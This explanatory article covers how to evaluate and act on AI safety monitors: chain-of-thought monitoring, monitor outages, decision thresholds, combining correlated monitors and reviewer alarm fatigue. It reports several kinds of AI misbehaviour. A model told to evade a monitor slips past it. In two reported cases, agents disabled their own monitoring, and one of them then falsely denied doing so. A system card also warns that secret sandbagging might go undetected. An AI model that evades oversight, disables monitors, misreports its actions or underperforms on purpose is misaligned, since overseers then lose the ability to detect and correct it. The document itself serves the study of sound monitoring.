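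The warning came within months, when control over the chain of thought rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in GPT-6 Astra at the same reasoning length, according to the technology news site Forkast. When researchers told Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only its chain of thought had a hit rate below 11%. If such a monitor had a 1% false alarm rate, the absence of a flag would reduce the odds of the event by only about 10%, whereas in the running example it reduces them by a factor of ten.

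That hit rate comes from a model instructed to evade, so it doesn't show that Astra evades on its own. A monitor that also reads the agent's actions may do better. But the result from the 13 earlier models is no longer a reason to trust chain-of-thought monitors in general when they raise no flag. OpenAI's system card also states that if Astra secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it", according to the AI publication Transformer.

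### Is the monitor running?

A monitor that has stopped working produces no flags, which looks to a reviewer the same as a period with nothing to flag. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October. In one, an agent doing a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. In the other, an agent moving a program to a new system removed its connection to the monitor, then falsely told the user it had not. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the monitoring, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken it.

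Such failures do the most damage when they coincide with the event. If the running example's monitor is off in a random 2% of sessions, it misses 11.8% of events instead of 10%. But if agents switch it off in half of the sessions that contain the event and in none of the others, it misses 55% of events, and silence reduces the odds of the event by less than half instead of by about 90%.

One remedy is a regular test signal, like the weekly test of a fire alarm. The developers stage a session with an obvious example of the event and check that a flag reaches the person who should receive it. If no flag arrives, they treat every unflagged session since the last successful test as "unknown" and examine them again once the monitor is working. With a test every hour, a complete failure can go unnoticed for about an hour plus the monitor's normal response time.

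The staged event has to be obvious, so that a miss points to a fault. If the monitor caught only 90% of staged events, one test in ten would fail even when everything was working. The developers could wait for three failures in a row before investigating. If the errors were independent, three tests in a row would all fail by chance only once in 1,000 times, but the developers would take longer to discover a real fault.

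The test signal also has to follow the same route as a real flag. In the first of OpenAI's cases, a test that checked only the monitor's verdict could have succeeded while the alerts to the security team were off. In the second, staged sessions in other programs would have raised flags as usual, because only one program had lost its connection. Developers can look for such gaps by keeping a count of sessions that the agents can't edit and comparing it with the number of verdicts the monitor returned. If the agents ran 1,000,000 sessions and the monitor returned 980,000 verdicts, someone has to find out why 20,000 are missing.

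## When should one flag, or several together, change what we do?

In the running example, a flag raises the probability of the event from 0.01% to 0.9%, whoever receives it. Its value depends on what the recipient can do about the event and what they could lose.

### The rule for acting on a flag

Let P be the probability of the event given the flag, L the loss that a review would prevent if the event is real, and C the cost of the review. The reviewer pays C every time and prevents L in a share P of cases. Reviewing is therefore worthwhile on average if

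P × L > C, or equivalently L / C > 1 / P

In the running example, 1 / P is 10,089 / 90, or about 112, so a $10 review is worth doing when L, the loss it would prevent, is more than about $1,120. L may be less than the total harm, because an agent may already have sent the data out by the time someone looks. It may also be more than the harm in one session, because a reviewer who finds the cause of one event can prevent others.

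The same rule applies to unflagged sessions, where the probability of the event is about 1 in 99,000, and to a company with no monitor, where every session has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

| Loss prevented, as a multiple of the review cost | Best policy without the monitor | Best policy with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Below 112 | Review nothing | Review nothing |
| 112 to 10,000 | Review nothing | Review flagged sessions |
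| 10,000 to 99,000 | Review everything | Review flagged sessions |
| Above 99,000 | Review everything | Review everything |

In the first and last rows, the monitor has no value for this decision, even though its flags are as informative as in the other two rows.

A flag can justify one response and not another. Suppose the event would cost $2,000, a review costs $10, and shutting the agent down wastes $200 of work. After a flag, the probability of the event is 0.9%, so the expected loss is about $18. That justifies the review but not the shutdown, which requires a probability of at least 10%. If the reviewer then concludes that the event is 90% likely, the expected loss rises to $1,800 and the company should shut the agent down. With the higher threshold τ from earlier, a third of flags are right, so a flag would justify an immediate shutdown.

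### Can one monitor be better for everyone?

Two companies with different costs may prefer different monitors. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, whatever their possible actions and stakes. For an event that either happens or doesn't, he proved that this holds exactly when the second source is what statisticians now call a *garbling* of the first. For monitors, this means someone could produce the second monitor's verdicts by adding noise to the first's, without looking at the sessions.

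The easy half of the proof is that anyone with the first monitor can add the noise themselves and then act as they would have with the second, so they can't be worse off. The harder half shows that if no such noise exists, at least one decision-maker would do better with the second monitor.

The monitor in the running example is better for everyone than one with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 2%, because we can use its output to imitate the worse monitor. To do so, we keep a random 88.8% of its flags and flag a random 1.1% of the sessions it left unflagged.

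Now compare our monitor, which we can call A, with monitor B, the same probe at the higher threshold:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| Probability of the event after a flag | 0.9% | 33% |
| Probability of the event after silence | 0.001% | 0.005% |

Neither is a garbling of the other:

1. To reduce A's hit rate to 50% with the fewest false alarms, we discard four-ninths of its flags at random. The false alarm rate falls only to 0.56%, which is far above B's.
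2. To raise B's hit rate to 90%, we have to flag 80% of its unflagged sessions at random. The false alarm rate rises to about 80%, which is far above A's.

Blackwell gives a simpler test for monitors with only two verdicts. One monitor is better for everyone if its flags raise the probability of the event at least as far as the other's, and the absence of a flag lowers it at least as far. B's flags raise the probability further, but the absence of a flag from A lowers it further, so some people should prefer A and others B. Both groups should prefer the probe's score to either verdict, since they can work out both verdicts from it.

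Many pairs of monitors will be like A and B, because the test is "quite demanding" (*Weighted Garbling*, 2024). A single measure of information can't replace it. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that a source which is better for everyone also reduces uncertainty at least as much on every measure in a family that includes entropy. A monitor that is better in Blackwell's sense therefore never has a lower C_ID, but a monitor with a higher C_ID may still be worse for a particular decision.

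### Accurate alarms that aren't worth acting on

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, compared the usual tests of monitors with the value of acting on their alarms. They used simulated robots controlled by two models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Each monitor watches the robot attempt a task and raises an alarm when it expects the attempt to fail. The study had three stages:

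1. The robots made 1,562 attempts, of which 262 failed. The researchers regularly saved the complete state of the simulator and the model.
2. They restored the saved states and ran 128,340 continuations. In some, the robot simply carried on. In others, it first performed a scripted recovery, such as letting go of the object and pulling back its arm.
3. They calculated the average cost of completing a task if someone stopped and reset the robot at every alarm, and compared it with the cost of never intervening.

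The study tested five monitors. One measures how long it has been since the arm last moved by more than a centimetre, and two are classifiers that read the model's internal representations. Since some monitors worked with only some of the test sets, there were 15 combinations of a monitor and a test set. Five criteria for detection and timing gave 75 verdicts on these combinations, and 61 of the verdicts were favourable. But in none of the 15 could the researchers show that resetting the robot at every alarm cost less than never intervening. (The criteria and test sets overlap, so these are not 75 independent results.)

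The monitor that measures lack of movement shows why. The researchers express costs in resets, and count the time for a typical successful attempt as a tenth of a reset. In one of the main test sets:

- A failed attempt lasts until the time limit of 220 steps. The monitor raises its alarm at step 133 on average, so a correct alarm saves 87 steps, worth about 0.09 resets.
- A false alarm costs about 1.24 resets, because someone has to reset the robot and it has to start a task again that it would have completed.
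- Successful attempts outnumber failures by more than six to one, and the monitor detects 88% of failures.

A false alarm therefore costs about 14 times as much as a correct alarm saves, and there are six times as many opportunities for one. The monitor breaks even only if its false alarm rate is below

0.88 × (0.09 / 1.24) / 6.3 ≈ 1%

The detector's actual false alarm rate was 7.25%, although the researchers had chosen the threshold to give 5%. Even a detector that stopped every failure at the first step would need a false alarm rate no higher than 2.0% to 3.3% in the two main test sets.

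The detection tests were also too easy. All the failures lasted until the time limit, so a score that only counted steps could separate them perfectly from the successes. When the researchers corrected for this, the movement monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

These results depend on the response to a flag and on how often the robot fails. Using the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the extra time by a factor of 3 to 13, though the researchers couldn't show that it beat never intervening in the main test sets. When they weakened one of the models so that it failed more often, a classifier did beat never intervening in three of six tests. In these simulations, failures only wasted time. If a failing robot could injure someone, a correct alarm would be worth far more and people could tolerate many more false ones.

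### When acting on an alarm prevents the event

The robot alarms are forecasts, so preventing a predicted failure removes the evidence that the alarm was right. Suppose a monitor predicts failure in 100 sessions, 60 of which would fail without intervention. Staff intervene in all 100 and prevent 50 of the failures, so the records show 100 alarms and 10 failures. If we counted the other 90 as false alarms, we would put the monitor's precision at 10% instead of 60%, and that estimate would fall further as staff prevented more failures.

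A forecast is false only if the event would not have happened even without an intervention. A monitor that forecasts an event is therefore sound if the event would happen in every session it flags without a response to the flag.

Ordinary records can't show whether it meets this condition. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) explains the same difficulty in medicine, where nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. One solution is to choose at random which flagged sessions to leave alone. If 60% of those sessions fail, the monitor's precision is about 60%. If only 10% of flagged sessions fail when staff intervene, intervening prevents about 50 failures per 100 flags.

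Developers can investigate a suspected data leak by letting a copy of the agent continue in a simulated environment with fake files and recipients. Leaving the suspected leak alone to see what happens would be irresponsible. However, the copy may behave differently if it notices the simulation.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents on the same tasks with and without interventions. A small language model predicted whether the agent would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. One agent, based on the model MiniMax-M2.1, answered 64% of a set of questions correctly when left alone but less than 39% with any version of the intervention. Another agent lost at most 4 percentage points. A third scored 57% when left alone, 51% when the system followed the predictions,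 and 49% when it intervened equally often but at random steps.

The interventions did harm because they disrupted attempts that would have succeeded. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails when left alone, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d). In a pilot with simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and in the full test the best intervention raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Developers can estimate all three numbers from a small pilot before they let a monitor interrupt an agent.

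Even a correct forecast of failure doesn't determine the best response. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents to the same point in a task and tried each available action from there. When the predicted probability of failure was above 0.7, handing the task to an expert was best in 46% of cases, and giving up was best in 48%, because the expert couldn't rescue the task either. Making the predicted probabilities more accurate overall doesn't help if these two kinds of case still get the same score. They therefore trained a controller on the results of each action instead of on failure alone. On 300 new tasks, the controller handed over to a stronger model less often than a system that responded to predicted failure (35% of tasks against 48%), and more of the tasks succeeded (45% against 37%).

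### Combining two monitors

Suppose we add a second monitor to the running example, with the same hit rate and false alarm rate as the first, and that the two monitors' errors are independent both in sessions with the event and in those without it.

| Verdicts | Sessions with the event | Sessions without it | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Only one flags | 18 | 19,798 | 0.09% |
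| Neither flags | 1 | 980,002 | 0.0001% |

If we act only when both monitors raise a flag, the hit rate is 81% and the precision is about 45%. Acting when either one does raises the hit rate to 99% but lowers the precision to about 0.5%.

We can choose between these policies using a rule for combined detectors from *Towards an information-theoretic framework of intrusion detection for composed systems* (Mages, Almgren and Rohner, 2022). The rule is to treat the monitors' verdicts as a single piece of evidence and raise an alarm if their joint likelihood ratio exceeds the slope from the earlier rule for choosing a threshold on an ROC curve. In the running example, that slope is about 10 if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and about 5 if it is 2,000 times as bad.

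If the monitors' errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two flags have a ratio of 90 × 90 = 8,100, while one flag and one silence have a ratio of 90 × 0.101, or about 9.1. The second monitor's silence therefore doesn't cancel the first one's flag, because the event is still about nine times as likely as it was beforehand. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, we should act only when both monitors flag the session, but if it is 2,000 times as bad, one flag is enough.

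### When the monitors make the same mistakes

The 45% figure depends heavily on the monitors' errors being independent. If they are, only 1% of each monitor's false flags coincide with the other's, which gives about 100 harmless sessions with two flags. If 10% coincided, perhaps because both monitors flag harmless discussions of hacking, there would be about 1,000 such sessions and the precision would fall to 7.5%. If all the errors coincided, the second monitor would only repeat the first, so the chance of the event after two flags would be 0.9%, and both monitors would miss the same 10 events.

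Language models that judge text often do make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examines a panel of nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39 between pairs. The panel was worth about as much as

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), a majority vote of 32 AI judges was more accurate than the best single judge on only one of three tests. Shared flaws in the models are not the only possible explanation, since some items may simply be hard for any judge. But a team that relies on two flags has the same problem whichever explanation is right.

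A monitor can also share errors with the model it watches. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that an AI judge overestimates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of AI judge, so choosing a different kind of monitor doesn't guarantee independence. Developers who combine two monitors should therefore run both on the same labelled sessions and count how often they are wrong together, instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

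Repeated flags from one monitor are even less likely to be independent. If a classifier mistakes a harmless command for a dangerous one, it will probably do so again when the agent retries. A series of flags can still justify a different response from a single flag. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the system asks the user for permission if Claude keeps attempting actions that the classifier blocks. Either Claude keeps trying something dangerous or the classifier keeps blocking legitimate work, and the user can help in both cases.

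### How people respond to frequent false alarms

All these calculations assume that reviewers judge each flag equally well however many false ones they have seen. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested this with volunteers from a university, many of them computing students. Each participant examined 50 simulated security alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. They had to decide which alarms to pass on to a senior analyst. The researchers assigned participants at random to one of two groups and didn't tell them how reliable the alarms were. These are the median results for the 51 participants in the analysis:

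| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time taken | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in the first row was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that more false alarms made people miss more attacks. The other two differences were significant. Layman and Roden conclude that a system with fewer false alarms would make analysts more accurate.

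The fall in precision is mostly the base-rate effect again. We estimate from the medians that people in the first group passed on about 21% of the false alarms they saw. If people in the second group had done the same, their precision would have been only about 40%, because they saw 43 false alarms and 7 real ones. The two groups made almost the same share of correct decisions, at 75% and 76% on average. The clearer result is that the second group needed 40% more time, though this may be because false alarms take longer to judge than real ones.

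The experiment lasted about an hour, and at most 86% of its alarms were false, compared with 99% of flags in the running example. Layman and Roden cite an earlier study, Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in which people did get worse at detecting malicious emails when 99% of the messages were harmless.

People may also respond to the wrong share of alarms. In other experiments that Layman and Roden cite, researchers told operators that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and the operators acted on roughly that share of its alarms. If the alarms all look alike, this is a mistake, because under the decision rule operators should act on all of them or none. Suppose an alarm is right 25% of the time and responding to a real one prevents a loss of 10 times the cost of responding. Each response then brings an average net gain of 1.5 times its cost, so an operator who ignores three-quarters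 of the alarms gives up three-quarters of the benefit.

If reviewers miss some of the real events among the flags, each review prevents less loss on average, so the loss at stake must be larger to justify a review. With reviewers who recognise 86% of events, the loss in the running example must be about 130 times the cost of a review, instead of 112 times. If they recognised only 5%, the share of dangerous requests that Claude Code's paid testers refused late in their sessions, it would have to be about 2,200 times the cost.
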